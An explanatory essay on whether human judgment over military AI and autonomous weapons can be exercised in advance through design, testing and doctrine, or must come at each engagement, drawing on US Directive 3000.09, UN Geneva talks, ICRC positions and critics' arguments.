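# Human judgment over military AI: deciding in advance through design and doctrine, or at each decision

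## What are the two places where human judgment can be exercised?

Armed forces have long used machines to find objects, sort them, propose which to attack and, with some weapons, attack them. As AI takes over more of these steps, governments disagree about when people must exercise judgment. People can do so in advance, when they design and test a system, write the doctrine and orders for its use, and decide to deploy it. They can also do so at the time of each decision, when they consider a specific target. States have debated the balance between the two at the United Nations for more than a decade, and since 2017 they have done so in a formal Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons.

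People can exercise judgment before a particular decision arises (advance judgment) or on the decision itself, based on the facts of that case (individual judgment). That decision is usually whether to go ahead with an engagement, meaning one application of force to one target. A single authorization may cover several engagements.

### One strike, followed backwards

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical strike. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to look for cover.

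The last choice before launch is made by a commander, who looks at what the reconnaissance found and approves an attack on that formation. The commander knows more about these particular tanks than anyone earlier in the chain, but the information is twenty minutes old at launch and older when the drones arrive. If the radio link holds, an operator can keep watching after launch and call the drones off. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security, describes the operator's work as guiding the system, observing it and ending engagements that go wrong. It also notes limits on how well operators can do this, since they tire of watching, get too much information at once and may be too slow to keep up with the machine.

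During planning, before the approval, a commander set limits on the mission, such as a bounded area, certain categories of military target, and a period after which the drones must stop. This commander knows the purpose of the operation and what intelligence staff expect to find on the ground. But commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how the area will change once the mission is under way. Just Security therefore recommends that they learn during planning under what conditions the system tends to fail.

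The mission must follow the rules of engagement, which are orders that state when, where, how and against whom the military may use force. Senior commanders issue these rules for a whole operation. They can consider the government's aims, the general character of the enemy and whether the fighting will be in towns or open country, but they don't yet know about this tank formation.

Doctrine, the standing guidance on how a force fights, is more general still. Under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff develops doctrine for the forces as a whole, while each service develops its own, along with tactics and training for each system. The people who write doctrine draw on past wars and exercises and must guess at the next war. Their doctrine can still strongly affect a single strike. Roorda (2015), in *NATO’s Targeting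 Process*, treats the alliance's procedure for choosing and attacking targets as a place where people decide under what circumstances a particular system may operate, given its abilities.

Testing comes before a system enters service and should continue when its software or surroundings change. In the United States the military services run the tests, and a separate Pentagon office oversees the standards for operational testing. Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, except for a few mostly defensive uses. In the second review they check, among other things, that crews can use the weapon within the rules of engagement that apply or are reasonably expected to apply, though the rules for the actual war may not exist yet. Testers can learn how often a system fails in the conditions they thought to try, but as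 Just Security points out, no testing can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts.

The engineers make their decisions while designing the system, often years before the strike. They choose the machine-learning technique, the data from which the system learns and the screen the operator will see, and they divide the work between people and the machine. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control and certification, compares this division to the daily work of controls engineers, who must assign each function, often without being sure whether a person or the machine would do it better. The engineers know how the system works, but they cannot know the brigade, the valley or the tanks that will be involved in the strike.

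People earlier in this chain have more time but fewer facts about the particular case. An engineer can spend months and run a thousand trials on a question that an operator has seconds to answer, but only the operator can see that a bus has stopped beside the tank. A commander who misreads a picture misdirects one attack, while an engineer who trains a system on unrepresentative pictures may cause it to misidentify the same kind of object in every engagement until somebody notices. Fixing the problem at that stage, however, also benefits every later engagement.

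### Substantive and nominal approval

An approval is substantive when the person giving it weighs the case and has the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. A nominal approval is recorded without that person weighing the case, though it may look identical to a substantive one in a log.

A substantive approval can still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized fire. The Rangers engaged the wrong location, and two of their own were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet. Exhaustion and danger limited how calmly anyone could weigh the decision, but Ramos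 took it in earnest, with the authority to hold fire and several sources of information that all pointed the same way. Ramos now thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, provided it informed the decision rather than making it.

CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, concludes from recent battlefield experience that human judgment at the moment of pulling the trigger is imperfect. It therefore wants further safeguards for civilians in targeting practice, policy and testing. This is a reason to value judgment exercised in advance, even where a person approves every shot.

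The law of war determines most of what an approver has to weigh. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty to take precautions is set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, and must call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

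Human approval can become a formality without anyone intending it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, can lead a person to accept a proposal that the available evidence should have put in doubt. Interface design can make this worse. Just Security calls human intervention "more symbolic than substantive" where an interface hides the system's uncertainty or restricts the means of overriding it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns that operators may also trust a system too little, and expects machine learning to worsen both problems. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

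A strike can be right even if its approval was nominal. If the people who designed, tested and limited the system did their work well, the drones may hit exactly what they should. But in that case, all the judgment behind the strike came from earlier decisions, not from the person who pressed the button.

### Three kinds of system

The kind of weapon partly determines how much a person has left to judge when force is used. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security. People set the Harpy's target profile beforehand. A target profile is the general description that triggers a strike when sensor data match it. Whoever launches the Harpy gives an advance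 authorization, meaning they permit the use of force before the specific target, time or place is known.

Users of a semi-autonomous weapon system intend it to engage only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. For example, operators largely piloted early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives onto its target and explodes. They gave up control only for the final dive, when the drone could pursue the selected target even after losing its data link. Under the Department of Defense's definition, a specific target group may be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of target or a model of tank, since an operator who selects a model has not selected any particular tanks.

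A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for a person to approve. It need not be new or use machine learning. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes SAGE, a computer system the United States built for continental air defence in the late 1950s. SAGE combined data from many radars to track reported targets and showed its operators which defences could reach them. The operators then gave the order. Later, SAGE could also send updates to the firing units without a person relaying them. Puscas does not count a weapon system as autonomous merely because it identifies a target and presents it to an operator who can decide whether to engage.

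Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can step in. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that, by design and by standard procedure, users run what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A change of procedure could make it autonomous again. The American definitions date from January 2023, and according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

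A finer scale separates cases that these categories lump together. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who adapt a scheme by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, distinguish five levels:

- A person selects the target and initiates the attack.
- A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
- A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
- A program selects and engages, under the eye of a person who can abort.
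- A program selects and attacks in line with goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement.

An operator who chooses among several targets has to compare them, while one who is asked to approve a single target can answer without comparing anything. A person formally decides in both cases, but nominal approval is easier to give when there is only one target.

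### Where the disagreement lies

Every strike draws on both kinds of judgment. Ramos personally gave the order on the ridge, based on the facts as they looked at that moment, and could also rely on what the article calls "decades of doctrine." At the other extreme, someone who decides to launch a Harpy on a given day over a given area exercises individual judgment about the launch and advance judgment about whichever radar the weapon later destroys.

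People often sort weapons by whether a human is "in the loop" and must approve each attack, or "on the loop" and can intervene. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) objects that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and determine when and where to use it. Deveraux cites Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer, who says the answer "depends upon where we draw the loop". Merel Ekelhof, then a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, made a similar point to diplomats in Brazil in 2020, in a talk published in FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Ekelhof said that people exercise control at several points and several levels of command, and that control while the weapon is in use is only part of that control.

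This description is accurate, and few critics need to deny it. But involving people at the start of the chain does not show that their judgment can replace that of a person at the end. The dispute is over how far, and where, advance judgment can replace judgment at each decision. Deveraux would let it replace a great deal. On this view, if a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful engagement, that planning supplies the judgment the launch requires, much as it does for other destructive munitions. Roorda also holds that weapons which perform targeting tasks without direct human input can be lawful in many situations, provided people still decide when and how to employ them in the circumstances of the time. For Ramos, the answer depends on terrain. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse with a target. In close combat on the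 ground, a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos does not believe that more data or computing power will let a machine replace the soldier who has to tell which.

The scattered tanks fall between these positions. On Deveraux's approach, a commander could foresee that the formation might break up and set limits for that before launch. But according to Just Security, drones that go on to search for single tanks, even inside the area the commander assigned, arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the choice of the formation. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be accountable for an unlawful strike.

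## What do governments that rely on advance judgment claim?

The United States has defended advance judgment in a Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012, and in a series of papers for the United Nations talks. Its central claim is that people decide on the use of force when they choose what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. In this view, a weapon that then finds a target within those limits is carrying out their decision.

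In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States also argued that such weapons let people consider targeting during development to an unusual degree. Engineers who can program a weapon's behaviour in a given combat situation can also ask what the law of war requires in that situation, and build in measures to protect civilians. The designer of an unguided shell can do little of this. The United States warned that new bans could therefore be counterproductive, slowing the arrival of more precise weapons and leaving armies with cruder ones.

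### Directive 3000.09

American policy rests on one sentence of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines terms such as "failure" and "target selection", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment".

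The sentence does not require a person to approve each engagement. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said in February 2021 that existing policy required a human to authorize the engagement at some point, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls this "simply wrong". The directive also does not ban any particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters when the department reissued it in January 2023. He described the new version as "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

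The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires testing, training and doctrine together to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that failures will be rare and limited. The weapon must also complete engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from the operator. The 2012 version mentioned time but not area. It also said that these measures would "ensure" the results, which is stronger than giving "sufficient confidence" in them.

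Under this requirement, drones pursuing the scattered tanks must break off or ask for human input if they leave the assigned area or run out of time. Within those limits, they may hunt for single tanks only if the commander intended that kind of search, and not just an attack on the original formation.

### Tests, reviews and exemptions

Before a weapon enters service, testers must examine its hardware and software, try it in realistic conditions and look for unexpected behaviour. For AI systems, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly on new data. Any later change requires checks that critical safety features still work.

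The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, to include operator error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so testers do not have to bring the risk down to zero. The department specifies that minimizing failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target.

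The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second, before the weapon enters service. In the first review, they verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes". Because this wording includes planning, they can count judgment that people exercise before launch. They also verify that the weapon's way of choosing targets, combined with the plan for its use, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

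By the second review, the weapon's developers must have gone beyond plans and demonstrated that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment with the actual interface, doctrine and training. Lawyers must have completed their review, and the military must have a way to notice changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. A modified weapon must go through the first and second reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

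Four groups of weapons need no senior review, though ordinary acquisition rules still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only materiel (equipment rather than people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel
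- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, to materiel

The 2023 text adds the exemption for the defence of uncrewed vehicles and drops an older safeguard. In 2012 the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select new targets by themselves if communications failed. Dropping this rule may make little practical difference, because a drone that its makers intend to choose targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and so needs senior review anyway. However, the present exemption depends on what people intend the weapon to do, while the old rule covered its actual behaviour.

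The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the military services to have lawyers review every weapon they acquire or modify. A legislative provision catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and its expected duration.

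The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon system. It often won't cover decision-support software that proposes targets either, unless the software is part of a weapon. When the software is not covered, no review under the directive checks whether the person who approves those targets has the time and information to reject them.

### Why the United States separates judgment from control

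In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States told the Geneva experts that it meant its standard of "appropriate" human judgment to be flexible. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of war and the setting, and even between functions of the same weapon. The United States argued that less human involvement is sometimes better, as with defences such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

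The paper then distinguishes judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. According to the United States, an operator who can control every aspect of a weapon, but reflexively presses a button to approve each strike it recommends, exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". American officials conclude that requiring a person at the controls would not guarantee the judgment that people want from such a requirement.

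These governments also argue that automation can improve judgment. When software handles basic tasks, an operator has more time to understand the wider situation. Automation can serve a person's intentions even when it takes control away from them. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft when a crash into the ground is imminent, then returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

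That example is easy because a pilot's wish not to hit the ground hardly ever changes, whereas a commander's wish to strike a target can change quickly. The same paper describes a ceasefire negotiated after a commander authorizes an attack but before the weapon engages. Attacking the authorized target may then count as unintended. The American rule addresses this by requiring a weapon to finish within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. This helps only if the commander set the time limit with such changes in mind.

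On this view, the commander makes the legal judgments and gives the weapon only a task simple enough for it to perform reliably. For instance, if a whole enemy headquarters complex is a military objective, the commander can confine the weapon to it, much as gunners direct artillery at an area. Or designers can fit the weapon with a sensor for signals that civilian objects generally don't emit, such as enemy radar signals.

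Many governments want a treaty to require "human control". The United States objects that states understand the phrase in different ways, and that lessons about controlling one weapon may not apply to another. It adds that treaties on the law of war aim at distinction, proportionality and precautions, and have never treated control as an aim in itself. In its view, control is useful so far as it helps achieve those aims, and a homing missile can increase a state's control over force even though nobody steers it in flight. The United States also expects any codified standard to become obsolete soon as the technology changes.

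The United States argues that people remain accountable for their decision to use a weapon, however it works, and that a machine is not a moral agent that can take over a commander's responsibility for the result.

The distinction between judgment and control is sound, and the button example shows that control is not enough. But judgment can still depend on control. A commander who learns of a ceasefire after launch may correctly judge that the attack should end, yet can't act on that judgment if nobody can stop the weapon.

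### Targets that nobody knew of at activation

*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describes three ways to use autonomous functions. A commander can use them to hit an already chosen target more reliably, as with a homing missile. Software can help the commander choose targets. Or a weapon can find and attack particular targets that its commander or operator did not know about when they activated it.

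A commander may rely on software's assessment if doing so is reasonable given how often the software mistakes civilian objects for military ones and how urgent the decision is. The commander must also give the assessment appropriate weight beside other information, such as intelligence reports.

An attack on unknown targets needs more preparation because the law of war still applies to it. The United States describes two ways to satisfy the duty of distinction in such an attack. The area where the weapon operates may itself be a military objective, or the commander may intend to attack potential targets of a certain kind, such as incoming projectiles, with a weapon that identifies them reliably enough.

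The commander must also estimate whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. To do this, the commander considers the civilians likely to be in the area while the weapon operates, how many military targets the weapon is likely to meet, its record in selecting such targets, the danger to bystanders when it hits one, and how well any precautions work. Precautions may include warning aircraft or ships, monitoring the weapon, and using mechanisms that destroy or disable it after a miss.

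In this fullest form of advance authorization, the commander weighs a range of possible strikes together and approves them as a group. The commander accounts for a bus that stops beside one of the tanks only through an estimate of the area's normal civilian traffic. That estimate may be good for the whole operation but badly wrong for the minute when the weapon fires.

Designers, developers, officials who approve a weapon, commanders and operators are each responsible for their own decisions under the law of war, and the state is responsible for what its armed forces do. The United States adds that the law judges a decision on the information available at the time, and that accidental harm from a malfunction is not in itself a violation. So if all of these people decided reasonably, a weapon could kill civilians by accident without any of them having broken the law. The same is true of a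 conventional bomb with a faulty fuse, but with an autonomous weapon, more of the relevant decisions are made far from the strike by people who could not have known its circumstances.

### The March 2026 wording and the British position

At the Geneva session of March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. American delegates argue that the law already requires human judgment where it matters most, and that a fixed standard would put their forces at a disadvantage against enemies who accept none. For example, a counter-drone system under heavy attack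 may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition in a city.

The phrase "appropriate levels" raises the question of how much judgment a given use requires. The new wording, "good faith" and "care", shifts attention to how honestly and diligently people decide, at whatever stage. A planner who sets limits conscientiously could meet that standard even if nobody looks at the targets afterwards.

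The Lieber Institute takes the directive to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system when necessary. The text is looser than that. It requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and a way to disengage AI systems that behave in unintended ways, but its definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that an operator cannot override. The institute also warns that the flexible standard could become "more formal than substantive" without minimum review procedures, more explainable systems and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

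Britain has publicly supported much of the American reasoning. The two countries proposed draft articles to the Geneva group with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The articles, which the United States summarized in its 2024 submission, would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to conduct engagements for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. People could rely on other autonomous weapons to identify, select or engage targets if they did so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether such reliance was lawful could depend on the weapon's expected performance, the alternatives in customary military practice and the urgency of the situation.

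Under the articles, commanders and operators may direct attacks at "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives. The word "potential" covers targets the operator did not know of at activation, so Britain and the United States agree on this point, and neither holds that the law requires separate approval for every strike. However, a joint proposal on the law does not settle how much human involvement Britain requires of its own forces, because a government can adopt a stricter policy than the law requires.

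### Would Congress change the standard?

The directive is Pentagon policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to do so within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September. The January 2023 text was still the latest version in July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. It then took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

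The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the standard into law through the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. As Bloomberg Law reports in *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would let the military use lethal force through AI or autonomous technology only with "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also legally require the directive's review process.

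Several provisions go further than the directive. Designers would have to let operators supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. Systems would have to supply adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon would also set up a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Parts of the text come from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), was specifically about human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons.

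The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons. It would also give more work to the office that oversees operational testing, whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like in practice. The bill would therefore put the word "appropriate" into law without defining it.

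The Senate Armed Services Committee approved *S. 4784* (2026) by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The bill went onto the Senate calendar on June 15. The House version contains its own instructions on autonomous weapons policy. The Senate's provisions will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass a common text that includes them and that text becomes law.

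### What would show that someone had breached the standard?

Anyone with access to the records could easily recognize some breaches of the directive. For example, the military might field a non-exempt autonomous weapon without the two approvals or a waiver. A commander might run a weapon autonomously when officials had approved it only for semi-autonomous use. A drone might keep attacking after its time limit, or a service might send crews into action without certifying their training.

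A strike on the wrong target would prove less, because the Department of Defense asks for an acceptable risk of unintended engagements and accepts that some will happen. A rate of such strikes well above what the testers had accepted would be stronger evidence. The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Investigators could compare a weapon's combat record with those thresholds, but the directive does not require anyone to publish them, the test results or the findings of the senior reviews.

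It is harder to show that people exercised too little judgment. Investigators could examine how long operators had for each target, what their screens showed and how often they rejected a proposal. If operators approved nearly everything within seconds, including strikes that the evidence in front of them contradicted, they would resemble the operator in the 2018 paper who reflexively presses a button.

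Yet even this would not settle the matter under the American standard, because officials could answer that planners and designers had already supplied enough judgment and that little was appropriate at that stage. To make that claim testable, they would have to state before a weapon's first use which decisions depend on the operator's judgment and which depend on limits set earlier. The senior reviewers must form some view of this when they approve a weapon, but the directive does not require them to record it in a form that an investigator could later compare with what the crew did.

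## Why do critics say this leaves approval without content?

Critics of the American position object to treating the judgment of designers, testers and planners as if somebody had considered the strike itself, though they rarely deny that these people exercise judgment. Some conclude that advance judgment can never be enough. Most would still require people to exercise some minimum of judgment when they use a weapon, and the critics' arguments better support this more limited demand.

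### A standard that no weapon could fail

People design every weapon, choose what will set it off, and decide to use it. If any one of these choices counts as the human judgment a standard requires, every weapon meets the standard. Even an anti-personnel mine would pass, since its designers chose the pressure that triggers it and a soldier chose where to lay it. Yet most states have banned such mines because they kill indiscriminately.

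The same difficulty affects "meaningful human control", the phrase that many critics prefer. *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control* describes how states could agree to the phrase but interpret it differently. One might want an operator who can veto the weapon's actions, while another might regard "the original programming alone" as enough control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also calls "meaningful" too vague to be useful, because on the loosest reading an engineer exercises control by coding part of the targeting software, and the deployed weapon then makes the individual decisions. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, calls the current requirement "little more than an empty box".

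Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reviewed the Pentagon's 2023 directive with a Harvard law clinic. They objected that the Pentagon had not defined "appropriate" or said who decides which level of judgment meets the standard. They also criticized the removal of several references to "control", a word they prefer because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act of stopping a weapon. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that referring only to judgment was cleaner.

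The senior reviews could have given the phrase a meaning case by case, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a senior review, seven years after the directive introduced the reviews. The Congressional Research Service gave an innocent explanation, that the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. In January 2023, an official declined to say whether any particular weapon had been through a senior review.

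Dan Saxon, a lawyer then at Leiden University College, criticizes the wording more strongly. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), Saxon argues that "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control" both "solve little", since each has several possible meanings and neither is a legal standard. In *A human touch* (2016), a chapter on the directive, Saxon predicts that faster weapons will eventually make the American phrase "ineffective and irrelevant". Armed forces want such weapons largely because they act faster than an enemy can. An operator who stops to think gives up some of that advantage, so commanders have a reason to discourage pausing, and in the end the weapon may act too quickly for anyone to intervene. Officials could still call whatever judgment remained appropriate for such a fast weapon.

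Saxon uses this point against two military lawyers, Schmitt and Thurnher, who argue, much as Deveraux does, that people are never really out of the loop. Saxon replies that people are effectively out of it once a weapon uses force too fast for them to influence it.

Defenders of advance judgment have a good answer to the charge that no weapon could fail their standard. An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, traces "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. It notes that Moyes never required physical control over the weapon, and it rejects the idea that somebody must pull the trigger for every shot. It counts the "systems, processes, and doctrines" that people create to manage war as human control, but holds that a weapon which does not comply with the resulting rules is impermissible. A broad idea of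 control can therefore exclude some weapons, as long as people write down the conditions beforehand, such as the Pentagon's limits on time and area. The critics have shown that human involvement in design proves nothing by itself and that "appropriate" needs a stated minimum, but not that judgment must come at the moment of the strike.

### A target that nobody has chosen

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects that people who activate an autonomous weapon do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. The group Article 36 calls this the key feature of such weapons in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, a response to a draft from the Geneva talks. Sensors and software determine the exact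 object, time and place after the last human decision.

Critics argue that whether a strike is lawful and right depends on facts about a particular target at a particular moment, and that the user of an autonomous weapon lacks those facts. Therefore, they say, the user cannot have judged that particular strike, and has at most judged a range of possible strikes.

The ICRC accepts that people can do this, but only where strict limits keep the number of potential outcomes small. Before activation, the commander must assess every strike the weapon could make, throughout its area and for as long as it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes after activation. A commander can think through most of what drones might meet if they hunt tanks for twenty minutes over empty desert. During six hours over a town, the drones might also meet buses, ambulances, crews trying to surrender and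 tanks parked beside a clinic.

The kind of target also matters. Some objects, such as warships, military radars and incoming missiles, are military objectives by nature, and their status is unlikely to change between activation and the strike. Others, such as a civilian lorry that carries ammunition in the morning and vegetables in the afternoon, are military objectives only because of how they are used. A target profile can describe the lorry but not its changing legal status. The ICRC thinks the problem is even harder with people, who can surrender or be wounded at any moment.

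Human Rights Watch put more weight on timing in a 2025 statement to the Geneva group. It agreed that people don't need absolute control, but said they should exercise control at the time of attack, "not long before". The value of limits set in advance depends on how good they are and how early people set them. An off-switch, often proposed as the remedy, helps only if the operator has time to use it, and Article 36 also warns against treating one as a solution in itself. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, published on an Australian military education site, takes a strict view on timing and says human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for control in use.

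But soldiers have always used force with incomplete knowledge. Saxon points out that a rule requiring commanders to be able to react to any change after planning an attack would outlaw artillery shells, rockets and missiles that crews cannot redirect in flight. The critics can reply that the gunner at least chose the place and, within a minute or so, the time. With an autonomous weapon, the target, time and place may all remain undecided for hours.

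The difference is therefore one of degree, and the ICRC's account of current practice confirms this. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Advance judgment can work in these conditions because little is left undecided. The argument from ignorance works against an advance authorization that covers more situations than the person giving it could have considered, but not against a tightly limited one. Article 36 itself wants limits on a weapon's types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and people set all of these in advance.

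### Many decisions, none about this strike

Critics also object to spreading the judgment across so many people. In a book on autonomous weapons and norms, Bode and Huelss describe "a drastically distributed agency" and say that human reasoning will probably be unable to reach decisive parts of it. In the case of the tank-hunting drones, the engineer, the tester, the lawyer and the commander may each answer their own question carefully and correctly without any of them having decided whether to strike the tank that now has a bus beside it.

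Spreading judgment across engineers and commanders also makes blame harder to assign. The engineer can say the commander chose the valley, and the commander can say nobody explained how the software behaves around buses. Article 36 argues that states can fairly hold users responsible only if those users had meaningful control over the effects of what they deployed.

On the other side, *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes the military ethicist George Lucas, who holds that morality and legality are a property "of the system as a whole", including its people, and not of its machine parts alone. Just Security adds that developers' choices about training data and screens have legal consequences. Developers who choose well contribute judgment to every later strike.

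Ordinary bombing supports this reply up to a point. Saxon describes fighter pilots who fly to targets that others have selected, check that the bomb has the right coordinates and seems to be working, and release it. The pilot does not reassess the strike, because that is the job of the chain of command and the officer who approved the mission. So the person who carries out a strike need not be the one who judged it.

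In that example, however, somebody in the chain chose the particular bridge or bunker. An autonomous weapon may strike a target that nobody chose, and that, rather than the number of people involved, is what makes the approval empty. Armies could meet much of the objection by naming one person who accepts the whole range of possible strikes and knows what the engineers and testers found. That person would still be judging a range rather than a particular strike, so the limits the ICRC wants would still be necessary.

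### Can people write moral judgment down in advance?

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for an objection that better technology could not remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) reconstructs their argument as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, meaning reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
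2. People cannot codify moral judgment.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

These critics add a premise from just war theory, the ethics of war, that those who act in a war must be able to act for moral reasons. For the second step of their argument, they draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying even a subtle moral code mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment consists of general principles at all. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) similarly appeals to "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to particular situations.

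The argument only partly applies to the American position, in which people do the judging and the weapon only carries out a limited task. The Blog of the APA agrees that near-future weapons are not moral agents and "inherit their goals from us". But the second premise, that no list of rules covers every case, is a problem for advance judgment even without the rest of the argument. If it is true, the people who wrote the target profile did not judge the cases they failed to foresee.

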